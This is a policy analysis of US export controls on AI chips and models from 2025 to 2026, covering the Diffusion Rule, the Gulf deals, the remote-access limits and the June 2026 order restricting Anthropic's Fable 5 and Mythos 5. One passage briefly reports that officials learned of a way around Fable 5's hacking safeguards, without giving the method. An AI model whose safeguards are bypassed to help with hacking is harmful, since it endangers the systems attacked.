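
The 7 per cent limit could rule out universal status for the Japanese company. To put 20,000 chips in Poland, it would have to own about 286,000 chips of the same rating, including the new ones. If it owned 100,000, it could put only 7,000 there. Universal status therefore suited the largest cloud companies, and a medium-sized Japanese one would have needed national status or an individual licence.

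The rule was unclear about whether Poland's cap could block that licence. One provision gave any company from a favoured country a presumption of approval, wherever the chips were going. But according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips approved under a licence counted against the host country's cap.

The Polish company could also apply for an individual licence, which would use 40 per cent of Poland's cap, leaving room for only one more project of that size. The company would have to submit a purchase order with its application, and the licence would normally last one year instead of the usual four.

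National status would suit the Polish company better. Its 316 million TPP is about half the allowance for early 2025, and none of it would count against Poland's cap. But the company would have to meet the full security guidelines, and the Polish government would probably have to negotiate an arrangement with Washington first. Such an arrangement was the rule's main incentive for middle-group governments, since it could double the national cap and make it possible for their own companies to become approved operators.

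The chip limits alone would not have enforced the training ban. If 20,000 of these chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they could reach the rule's training threshold in about five months. To know what the chips were doing, BIS would have had to rely on the operator's promises and records, and on inspections.

### Where model weights could go

The rule controlled the unpublished weights of models above the threshold, and the recipient's ownership mattered more than where it stored them. A developer needed no licence to send weights to a company from the United States or a favoured ally. That company could store them anywhere except a barred destination, provided the facility met the security conditions. An American company could therefore keep controlled weights in Warsaw, while a Polish company with an equally secure data centre needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by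 default.

The rule restricted model weights more tightly than chips because a thief can copy weights and send them around the world in moments, but cannot copy chips. A single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model.

The company storing the weights had to meet the main requirements for approved operators' buildings, networks and staff, even if it was not an approved operator itself. It also had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through each connection to those devices. If the permitted rate would allow the full set of weights to be extracted through a connection within six months, that connection could offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions.

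Copying a model with a trillion one-byte weights in six months requires a steady flow of about 63 kilobytes a second. A service answering thousands of people at once could easily send out more than that, so it would have to be built to return only the model's answers. A connection limited to a lower rate would not need this restriction.

The rule also let permanent employees of American and favoured-ally companies work with controlled weights whatever their nationality, without the licence that the deemed-export rule would otherwise have required. Customers abroad could still use finished models over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on such access.

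### Objections from Europe and industry

The favoured list included ten of the EU's 27 members and left out the other 17, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece. On the day BIS issued the rule, the European Commission publicly expressed concern that it restricted some member states and their companies. The Commission argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

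The division would have been awkward inside the EU's single market, where companies can normally move goods and open branches in other member states without permission. Moving chips from Frankfurt to Warsaw would have required US authorisation as a re-export. A Polish company would have needed a licence even to install chips in a data centre in Frankfurt, though BIS would have presumed approval.

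BIS justified the worldwide licence requirement by citing credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Those reports are a good reason to watch sales in many countries, but they don't explain why BIS treated Poland as a greater risk than Spain.

Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India were also in the middle group. Their governments could seek a larger cap, but the rule contained no procedure for joining the 18. In the 1980s, however, Washington had let Switzerland earn, in stages, nearly all the licensing benefits of a COCOM member. A middle-group government that tightened its export controls in 2025 could expect more chips in return, but had no assurance of the same treatment as the 18.

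Nvidia objected that the rule would slow innovation and control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The second complaint was only partly fair, because BIS had widened an existing exception to let suppliers send chips not designed or marketed for data centres to any country outside the barred group without an individual licence. Nvidia's data-centre business, however, would have faced the caps directly.

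The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, complained that the government had rushed out a major change without meaningful input from industry. The White House cited ten months of discussions with companies, members of Congress and foreign partners. But BIS had not published a draft for comment. It invited comments for 120 days after issuing the rule. By then the list of countries was public and the excluded governments had taken offence.

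Critics also warned that capped countries would buy Chinese chips instead. That depended on whether Chinese suppliers could offer enough comparable chips. The risk was greater in the later years of the schedule than in 2025, because the national caps stayed fixed while Chinese manufacturers had time to expand.

### The decision not to enforce the rule

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Europe and industry had raised similar objections, but the new administration might have dropped its predecessor's rule even without those objections.

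Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. Until that notice appeared, the text of the regulations still required a licence to ship chips to Poland, so a company shipping without one was relying on BIS's announcement.

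The government had begun to put the system into operation before May. Companies could use the new exceptions and apply for operator status from January. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* records that officials created export filing codes for the two kinds of operator. By February, BIS had a public dashboard for tracking each country's cap.

Exporters never had to comply with the rule's new restrictions, so it is unknown whether BIS was realistic in expecting only about 800 additional submissions, or whether officials could have decided universal applications in 30 days. There is also no evidence on how many middle-group companies could have afforded the security requirements, or whether the caps would have reduced smuggling. The 2007 programme in China had also looked workable as designed, but suppliers kept using their old licences and Beijing obstructed inspections.

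The political reaction is better evidence, because governments objected to the ranking before they had lost any chips because of it. A future system with a similar list would probably draw the same response. The episode also shows that a published schedule can guarantee little. The White House had described universal status as "global and enduring", and BIS had set allowances through 2027 so that companies could plan. Four months later, a company building in Poland no longer faced a cap, while one building in the United Arab Emirates still needed US permission and had no guaranteed allowance.

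## Chip licences by bilateral deal, May 2025–November 2026

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but took 18 months to replace it. In the meantime the United States negotiated access to advanced chips with one government or company at a time. The largest agreements were with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where buyers had needed US licences for advanced chips since 2023. In November 2026 BIS dropped the worldwide licence requirement and added one for five countries. Allied companies in those countries have almost no way to earn approval in advance.

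### The Emirati and Saudi agreements

The first of the Gulf deals dates from the Biden administration. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company with past ties to Huawei. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a contract between them that the US and UAE governments helped negotiate. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), it commits them to follow US export controls, raise their security standards and prevent diversion. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can take disputes to arbitration in London. In September 2024 the US government approved chips for a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE.

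Under this arrangement, Washington relies on Microsoft to police G42, a company in which Microsoft has a stake and a board seat. The agreement also appears to cover only the systems Microsoft runs, and not G42's other projects.

The companies announced much larger projects in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf. Two of the projects involve Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

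| Project | Planned chips | Who runs the computing | Special safeguards disclosed by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, built by G42 | About 100,000 in the first phase | US companies, including OpenAI and Oracle | A partnership between the two governments, with details unsettled |
| Amazon and Humain | Undisclosed | Amazon runs the cloud service, Humain builds the models | None |
| Nvidia and Humain | 18,000 at first | Humain | None |

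Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. G42 would get 100,000, and American companies operating in the country would get the other 400,000. Chavez expected the licences to prohibit Chinese technology and personnel, and to require usage logs, audits and US inspection rights. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own.

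Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 60,000. The Diffusion Rule's national cap for 2025 to 2027 would therefore have covered about 13,000 of them, although approved operators had separate allowances. The UAE agreement allowed for 38 times as many in a single year.

The licences were smaller and came later. In October 2025 Stargate UAE was still waiting for permission, and nobody had disclosed a licence for Humain's first 18,000 chips. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of G42's expected supply for one year. It was also fairly close to the equivalent of about 26,000 GB300s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved national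 operator by the end of 2025.

The bigger change was in how companies got permission. The Diffusion Rule had published limits and security standards that any operator could read before applying. In 2025, a government that wanted the UAE's terms had no list of requirements to meet and couldn't read the full conditions the UAE had accepted. Negotiating each deal separately let Washington adjust the terms to the partner and to who would run the chips.

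Oversight of the chips depends heavily on who operates them. An American company running the cloud service can see which customers are using the chips and can cut off their access. At Humain's own data centres, US officials have to rely on licence conditions, reports and inspections.

Chavez, who formerly worked on public policy for Google and Microsoft, also warns of "drift". An operator might start with 100,000 licensed chips, then add a few thousand more, some extra power and another building. Each change is minor, but the site ends up much larger than the one officials assessed. The extra chips would still need licences, so BIS could notice the growth, but only if officials added up the earlier approvals instead of judging each application alone.

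### The AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for a country or region. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting other departments. Chosen packages get priority for government loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. At least 51 per cent of the hardware content must be American, so allied suppliers can take part but can't provide most of the hardware.

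Selection doesn't replace an export licence, because the order requires every package to comply with US export controls. Officials who backed a package may be inclined to approve its licences quickly, but the order doesn't guarantee quick approval. Chavez points out that the order also doesn't make anyone responsible for monitoring how buyers use the technology.

The programme offers little to a buyer like Humain, which has plenty of money but needs permission. It could do more for countries that can't afford a data centre. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the government to use the programme for economic statecraft and warns against "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway".

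The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign. Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026. Members promise to cooperate on supply chains and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is not a treaty, and it gives members no right to a licence. BIS added Singapore to the countries that need a licence 11 months after Singapore joined.

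### Chip plants in China lose their status

Chip factories in China provided the fullest test of how long pre-vetted status lasts. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix held validated end-user (VEU) status for their plants there, and the United States had extended it indefinitely in October 2023.

Less than two years later, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed both companies' plants from the list, along with Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). BIS published the rule on 2 September, and it took effect on 31 December. *New Limits on Exports of Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology to China* mentions press reports that Taiwan's TSMC would also lose its status for its plant in Nanjing.

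BIS described the programme as a loophole that let a few foreign chipmakers operate without licences their competitors needed. It did not accuse the companies of breaking their conditions. It said it would grant licences for what the plants needed to keep running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology.

PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) reports that BIS expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, requiring 495 hours of paperwork in total. That is about half an hour per application, which is plausible for filling in the form but excludes the wait for an answer.

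Around the end of 2025 the United States gave Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC annual licences covering equipment for their Chinese plants in 2026. These spared suppliers most of the applications for individual shipments. But the chipmakers have to apply again each year, and a factory takes much longer than a year to pay for itself.

Samsung's and SK hynix's plants were in China, where Washington has steadily tightened controls since 2022, so an operator in a friendly country could reasonably hope for better treatment. But both companies supply memory for American AI chips and are based in a US ally, advantages that most operators lack, and they still lost an indefinite permission without having done anything wrong. A smaller company that borrows to build a data centre should probably treat VEU status as a faster way to get chips, and not count on keeping it for the life of the building.

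### Laboratory tests for chips sold to China

While the US government was withdrawing trusted status from allied companies, it was preparing to let China buy more powerful chips. The January 2026 rule ended the presumption of refusal for some of these sales and made independent laboratory testing a condition. This rule is the clearest case so far of AI export licensing using a laboratory certificate.

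The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the testing works as follows:

1. The exporter states the chip's specifications in its licence application and chooses a laboratory.
2. The laboratory picks a sample from each shipment and measures processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of connections to other chips.
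3. If the results are at or below the stated figures, the laboratory certifies them.
4. The exporter sends the certificate to BIS before the chips leave the United States.

BIS applies a presumption of denial to any application that includes neither the certificate nor a commitment to supply it before export. The laboratory may earn a fee but must have no financial stake in any party to the sale. BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

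The test should catch a chip that is more powerful than the exporter declared, but it doesn't show where the chip goes afterwards or who uses it. BIS relies on other conditions for that. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list any remote users based in China, Russia or six other places. A buyer that rents out the chips must not give models trained on them to users it hasn't disclosed. Total sales of a chip to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what the exporter has sold for use in the United States.

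Allied laboratories can't do the testing, because BIS requires it to be done in the United States by a US-headquartered laboratory. Security doesn't fully explain that restriction, since measuring a chip's speed involves no weapons secrets and a British or Japanese laboratory could do it from the same instructions. Tariff revenue may be part of the explanation. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* connects the policy to a 25 per cent tariff that importers pay when the chips enter the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore pass through the United States on their way to China and can be tested during the stop.

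The policy treats Chinese companies' foreign sites more strictly than their domestic ones. A company in Shanghai can have its application for H200s reviewed case by case, but BIS presumes refusal if the same company wants them for a subsidiary in Malaysia. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that such subsidiaries need licences wherever they are. BIS may prefer direct exports because it can attach conditions to them more easily, but American inspectors would probably find it easier to visit a site in Malaysia than one in China.

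### Certified operators and chips that prove where they are

Researchers and legislators have proposed giving faster licences to buyers who can prove their chips are secure. One approach is to certify the operator. Chavez suggests making VEU approval compulsory for very large or risky data centres, while simplifying its requirements. For close allies he proposes "bilateral VEUs", in which the partner government would help set security standards and share enforcement.

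A bilateral scheme would address two problems with earlier programmes. China kept American inspectors away from approved companies after 2007, but a government that had helped write the rules could send its own inspectors. European governments might also object less to a standard they had agreed to than to one Washington had written alone. But BIS would have to rely on foreign inspectors' findings about chips it wanted to keep out of China.

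The consultancy Alvarez and Marsal has also proposed certifying partners. It has a commercial interest in the idea, since companies seeking a certificate would need advisers and auditors.

The other approach uses the chip itself to verify its location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. In the most common design, each chip contains a secret key. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. As with the data-centre timing check in the Diffusion Rule, a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby.

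A smuggler could still cheat by extracting the key and putting it in another device near the server, so someone has to check that the key is hard to extract. A shared assurance laboratory would be much better suited to this job than to testing models. A chip's security hardware stays the same after it leaves the factory, so a certificate wouldn't go out of date every month. Some European governments already recognise one another's deeper security evaluations of smart cards, which also have to protect a key from whoever is holding them.

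In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could report a chip's location. The software could help an honest operator support its licence application, but a smuggler would not install it.

Location checks also can't detect renting. If a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, the chips will pass every location test because they are in Malaysia. To detect renting, officials have to look at the operator's customers, which BIS began to require in November 2026.

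### Five new countries

BIS released its replacement for the Diffusion Rule in mid-November 2026, and the replacement took effect on 19 November. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ends the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. It still requires licences for exports to the countries of concern that needed them before the Diffusion Rule, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor.

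In the five countries, a buyer whose ultimate parent company is American doesn't need a licence, as long as the supplier reports the sale. No other buyer gets this exclusion, even one from a trusted country. The table shows how the rule would treat buyers of 20,000 advanced chips, assuming none of them plans to rent a large number to Chinese companies.

| Buyer | Site | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
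| Polish company | Poland | No |
| American company | Malaysia | No, but the supplier must report the sale |
| Japanese company | Malaysia | Yes |
| Malaysian company | Malaysia | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Poland | Yes, and BIS presumes refusal |

Poland is much better off than it would have been under the Diffusion Rule, which would have capped its supply of chips. A Japanese cloud company in Malaysia is worse off in one respect. Under the Diffusion Rule, it could have sought approval as an operator, which would have applied worldwide if the company was large enough. Now it has to apply for a licence, while an American competitor in Malaysia doesn't.

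The new exclusion gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage that BIS's stated concern about diversion doesn't fully justify. BIS based the exclusion on where a company has its headquarters, and US authorities can more easily investigate and punish an American company. But a Japanese or British company is also unlikely to smuggle chips, and its own government can prosecute it if it does. The Diffusion Rule had reflected this by giving companies from 18 favoured countries easier terms.

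### Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies

The rule also restricts remote access, wherever the data centre is. Before the rule, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could legally rent one abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that export controls did not cover providing computing power over a network. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

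BIS still does not treat renting out computing power as an export in itself, and the new control applies to the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the site will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Number that reaches the limit |
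|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| A chip just below the January 2026 limit for sales to China | Just under 21,000 | About 570 |
| Nvidia GB300 | About 60,000 | 200 |

Two hundred GB300s would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks. As chips improve, the limit will cover smaller installations unless BIS raises it. The limit is already well below what a company needs to train a leading model. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's training threshold. The limit therefore affects many customers who only want to run finished models or train small ones. BIS intended at least some of this, since it listed running advanced models among its concerns.

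A low limit also makes it harder to split up an order. A Chinese company could rent just under 12,000,000 TPP at each of ten unrelated data centres, but BIS counts the sites together if they share work and copy data between them as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The company could still use each site for a separate purpose, such as answering customers' questions in a different city.

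The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If the owner or operator of a Polish data centre starts with European customers and later wants to rent 300 GB300s to a Chinese company, it will then need a licence. The control also covers chips inside foreign-made servers, because BIS removed the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of US parts.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them a smaller security threat. But the operator has to know what a customer is doing to apply the exemption, and a customer could later use the same chips to train a language model.

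Data centres that already rent more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Operators have a good argument that they were entitled to rely on BIS's opinions from 2009 and 2014.

### The pre-vetted routes that remain

The November rule removed most of the advance approvals in the Diffusion Rule. The fullest list is in Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), an investor newsletter that praises the repeal and recommends Nvidia's shares. According to the newsletter, BIS removed the exceptions for allied companies and small orders, and the VEU system for data centres. BIS also dropped the control code for model weights, as Morrison Foerster confirms.

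Nobody seems to have used the data-centre system, so few operators will miss it. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the guidelines for national and universal operators were still in the regulations in August 2026. But by October 2025, Chavez had found no sign that BIS had approved any operator outside China and India, where the older VEU programme applied. He suggests that the requirements may have been too strict, or that governments may have preferred to negotiate their own deals for strategic projects. Companies might also have hesitated to spend money qualifying under a rule that BIS had promised to rescind.

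Several forms of advance approval survive:

- **The older VEU programme.** It still covers approved companies in China and India, apart from the chip plants that lost their status.
- **Advanced Compute Manufacturing.** BIS kept this licence exception, which covers chips and related items that companies need for manufacturing, not for running a data centre.
- **Approved chip designers.** When a factory makes an advanced chip for a designer that BIS hasn't approved or authorised, it must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip. The November rule leaves some designers fewer ways to disprove that, so approval is now worth more.
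- **The exclusion for American companies.** It works like a pre-vetted licence, except that BIS doesn't vet the buyer. The first monthly reports were due from 1 December 2026, according to Gayed.

None of these lets a Singaporean or Japanese operator prove that its Singapore data centre is secure and then receive chips freely. The operator can apply for a large licence that covers several shipments, as G42 and Humain did, but it has no published standard to aim for. BIS has moved from a complicated system for vetting operators to one based mostly on where a company has its headquarters. The new system is simpler to run, but it gives an allied operator no licensing benefit for spending money on better security.

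### Megaspeed and the evidence of diversion

A week after releasing the rule, BIS put seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List. The main one was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Johnson cites reports that it made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia's AI chips, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. US officials suspect Megaspeed of breaking export controls, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed has said that it conducted "lawful business".

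Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything under US jurisdiction, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had happened. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the American and Singaporean investigations were continuing when BIS listed the companies.

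If the suspicions are right, they support BIS's case for controlling sales to the region. A company able to place orders on that scale could divert far more chips than a smuggler carrying them in luggage. The owners of a listed company can register a new one, but a countrywide licence requirement lets officials examine the new company before it receives any chips.

The evidence is uneven across the five countries, however. BIS placed all seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. One company listed under Malaysia, PT Megaspeed International, has the prefix that Indonesian companies use, so Indonesia may be involved too. None of the seven is in Brazil, and the listing gives no reason to treat Brazil as riskier than its neighbours. BIS described the risk in the five countries as "higher-than-normal" in one part of its rule and "unacceptable" in another, which are quite different standards.

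The misplaced prefix may also explain a disagreement with Malaysia. According to 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the Malaysian authorities recognised only two of the three companies listed under their country. Malaysia can't investigate a company that isn't registered there, so such an error could delay a real case.

Singapore responded cautiously, saying it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). It has grounds for complaint, because its companies now face a licence requirement that American companies in the same city avoid, even though its authorities were already investigating Megaspeed and it had signed Pax Silica. BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, a lower status in the US export-control system and further licence requirements,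 but its summary describes no way for a country to earn removal from the list.

The remote-access limit deals with a gap that BIS had left open since 2009, and the diversion evidence justifies closer checks on large buyers in Southeast Asia. But that evidence doesn't justify treating a Japanese bank's data centre in Singapore as a greater risk than an American bank's. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It could fix much of the problem by extending the exclusion to companies from countries with strong export controls, or to any operator that passes an independent security audit.

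## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Allies who worried about losing access to American chips now knew they could also lose access to models they were already using.

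| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order on voluntary reviews of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 26 June | The department exempts selected American organisations for Mythos 5, and OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
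| 30 June | The department withdraws the licence requirement |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

### A voluntary review, then a compulsory licence

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June set up a voluntary review. Federal agencies develop secret tests of a model's hacking ability, and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before any "trusted partners" receive the model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that lobbying reduced this period from 90 days. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*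 considers this clause the most important in the text.

Ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement by another route, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. Such a letter tells one company that specified transactions now need a licence. The Commerce Department can send one without publishing a rule or inviting comments. It had already used these letters to block sales of AI chips to China, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that BIS has been relying on them more often.

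Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties.

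Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Fable had safeguards that restricted help with hacking, so Anthropic offered it to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it. US officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

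### Why Americans lost access too

The requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston would still have had access. Anthropic had to know every user's citizenship and residency to obey the order exactly. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

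A working check would have required each user to prove citizenship or US residency with an official document, which Anthropic would then have linked to the user's account. Even that would have missed many people who use Anthropic's models through other companies' products, because Anthropic receives those requests from the company's account and may know nothing about the person. Those companies would have had to check their own users and staff, and any automated agents working for them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls based on users' nationality.

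These checks would have restored access for American users but not allied ones. The order treated Britain and China alike, so a British user with a verified passport would still have needed a licence. To keep allies connected, the Commerce Department would have had to exempt named governments and companies. Anthropic would then have needed a separate service with accounts only for those organisations, each responsible for its own staff. The service would probably also have needed usage records that US officials could inspect.

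This would have been fairly easy for Mythos 5, since Anthropic was already supplying it to selected organisations, and would have amounted to a pre-vetted licence for model access. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so an allied service could have covered governments and large companies within a reasonable time, but not the general public.

### Who the trusted partners were

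On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex or to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Lutnick exempted whole organisations and their staff, nobody had to check each person's nationality.

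The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". A source quoted in Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations* said many belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give companies early access to Mythos so they could fix flaws in their software.

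No allied government or foreign-based company is known to have been on the list. Chatham House says all the partners came from the United States, and *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) also reports that only American firms would get access. The government did not publish the names, so the list may have included an American subsidiary of a foreign company. The British government could not use Mythos 5. The only foreigners known to have benefited were employees of organisations on the list, who could include a British engineer at an American bank.

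Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that access away within days. The British institute, UK AISI, had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order treated it as a foreign body too. A letter to the developer can therefore cut off an allied laboratory from a model it is testing. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allied businesses and governments had no contractual remedy.

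Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts the order with a US security memorandum issued a week earlier. The memorandum told American agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system they depended on. The order made Anthropic disable Mythos, which some allied governments were already using to look for weaknesses in critical systems.

Semafor reports that US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That is a good reason to vet each foreign partner, but a weak one for excluding the British and Japanese governments. American organisations' access was not guaranteed either, because Lutnick could change the list or bring back the licence requirement at any time, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back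 Mythos 5*.

The 26 June letter did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models four days later. He explained that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic still limited access to Mythos, the stronger model, and was consulting the government about adding international partners. Allies no longer faced a legal barrier to using Mythos, but they still had to wait for those talks.

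### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on the same day that the government partly restored access to Mythos. It had previewed the model's abilities to officials, who asked it to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI did so and shared the partners' names with the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes them as US companies. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and expected a broader release within weeks.

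| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before the restriction | Public | Selected organisations | Not yet released |
| How the government restricted it | Licence requirement | Licence requirement | Request to the company |
| Customers with access on 27 June | None | More than 100 US organisations | A small group of partners |

OpenAI's delay did much less damage than Anthropic's shutdown because it did not take away a service that customers had already built into their work. But allies had even less information, because OpenAI was following a request and there was no published order for them to read or challenge. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in comments reported by PYMNTS.

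### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS's regulations let the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

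The second power is hard to reconcile with an order covering every foreigner in the world. As for the first, four members of the House, two from each party, asked on 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act before it identified the models as an emerging technology. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they also asked what evidence officials had and what would persuade them to lift the controls.

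Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. He said the departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of these letters in general, but it doesn't settle whether the 2018 act required more for this one. BIS also issued the letter without the interagency review that an ordinary licence application normally goes through, even though the letter affected far more people.

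A larger legal question is whether someone who asks a model a question and receives an answer has received an export. Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them, so controlling the weights would affect only foreign employees who work with them.
- **The answers.** BIS's definition of "technology" includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify.
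- **Access to the running model.** This is the hardest to treat as an export, because the user receives neither the weights nor the source code.

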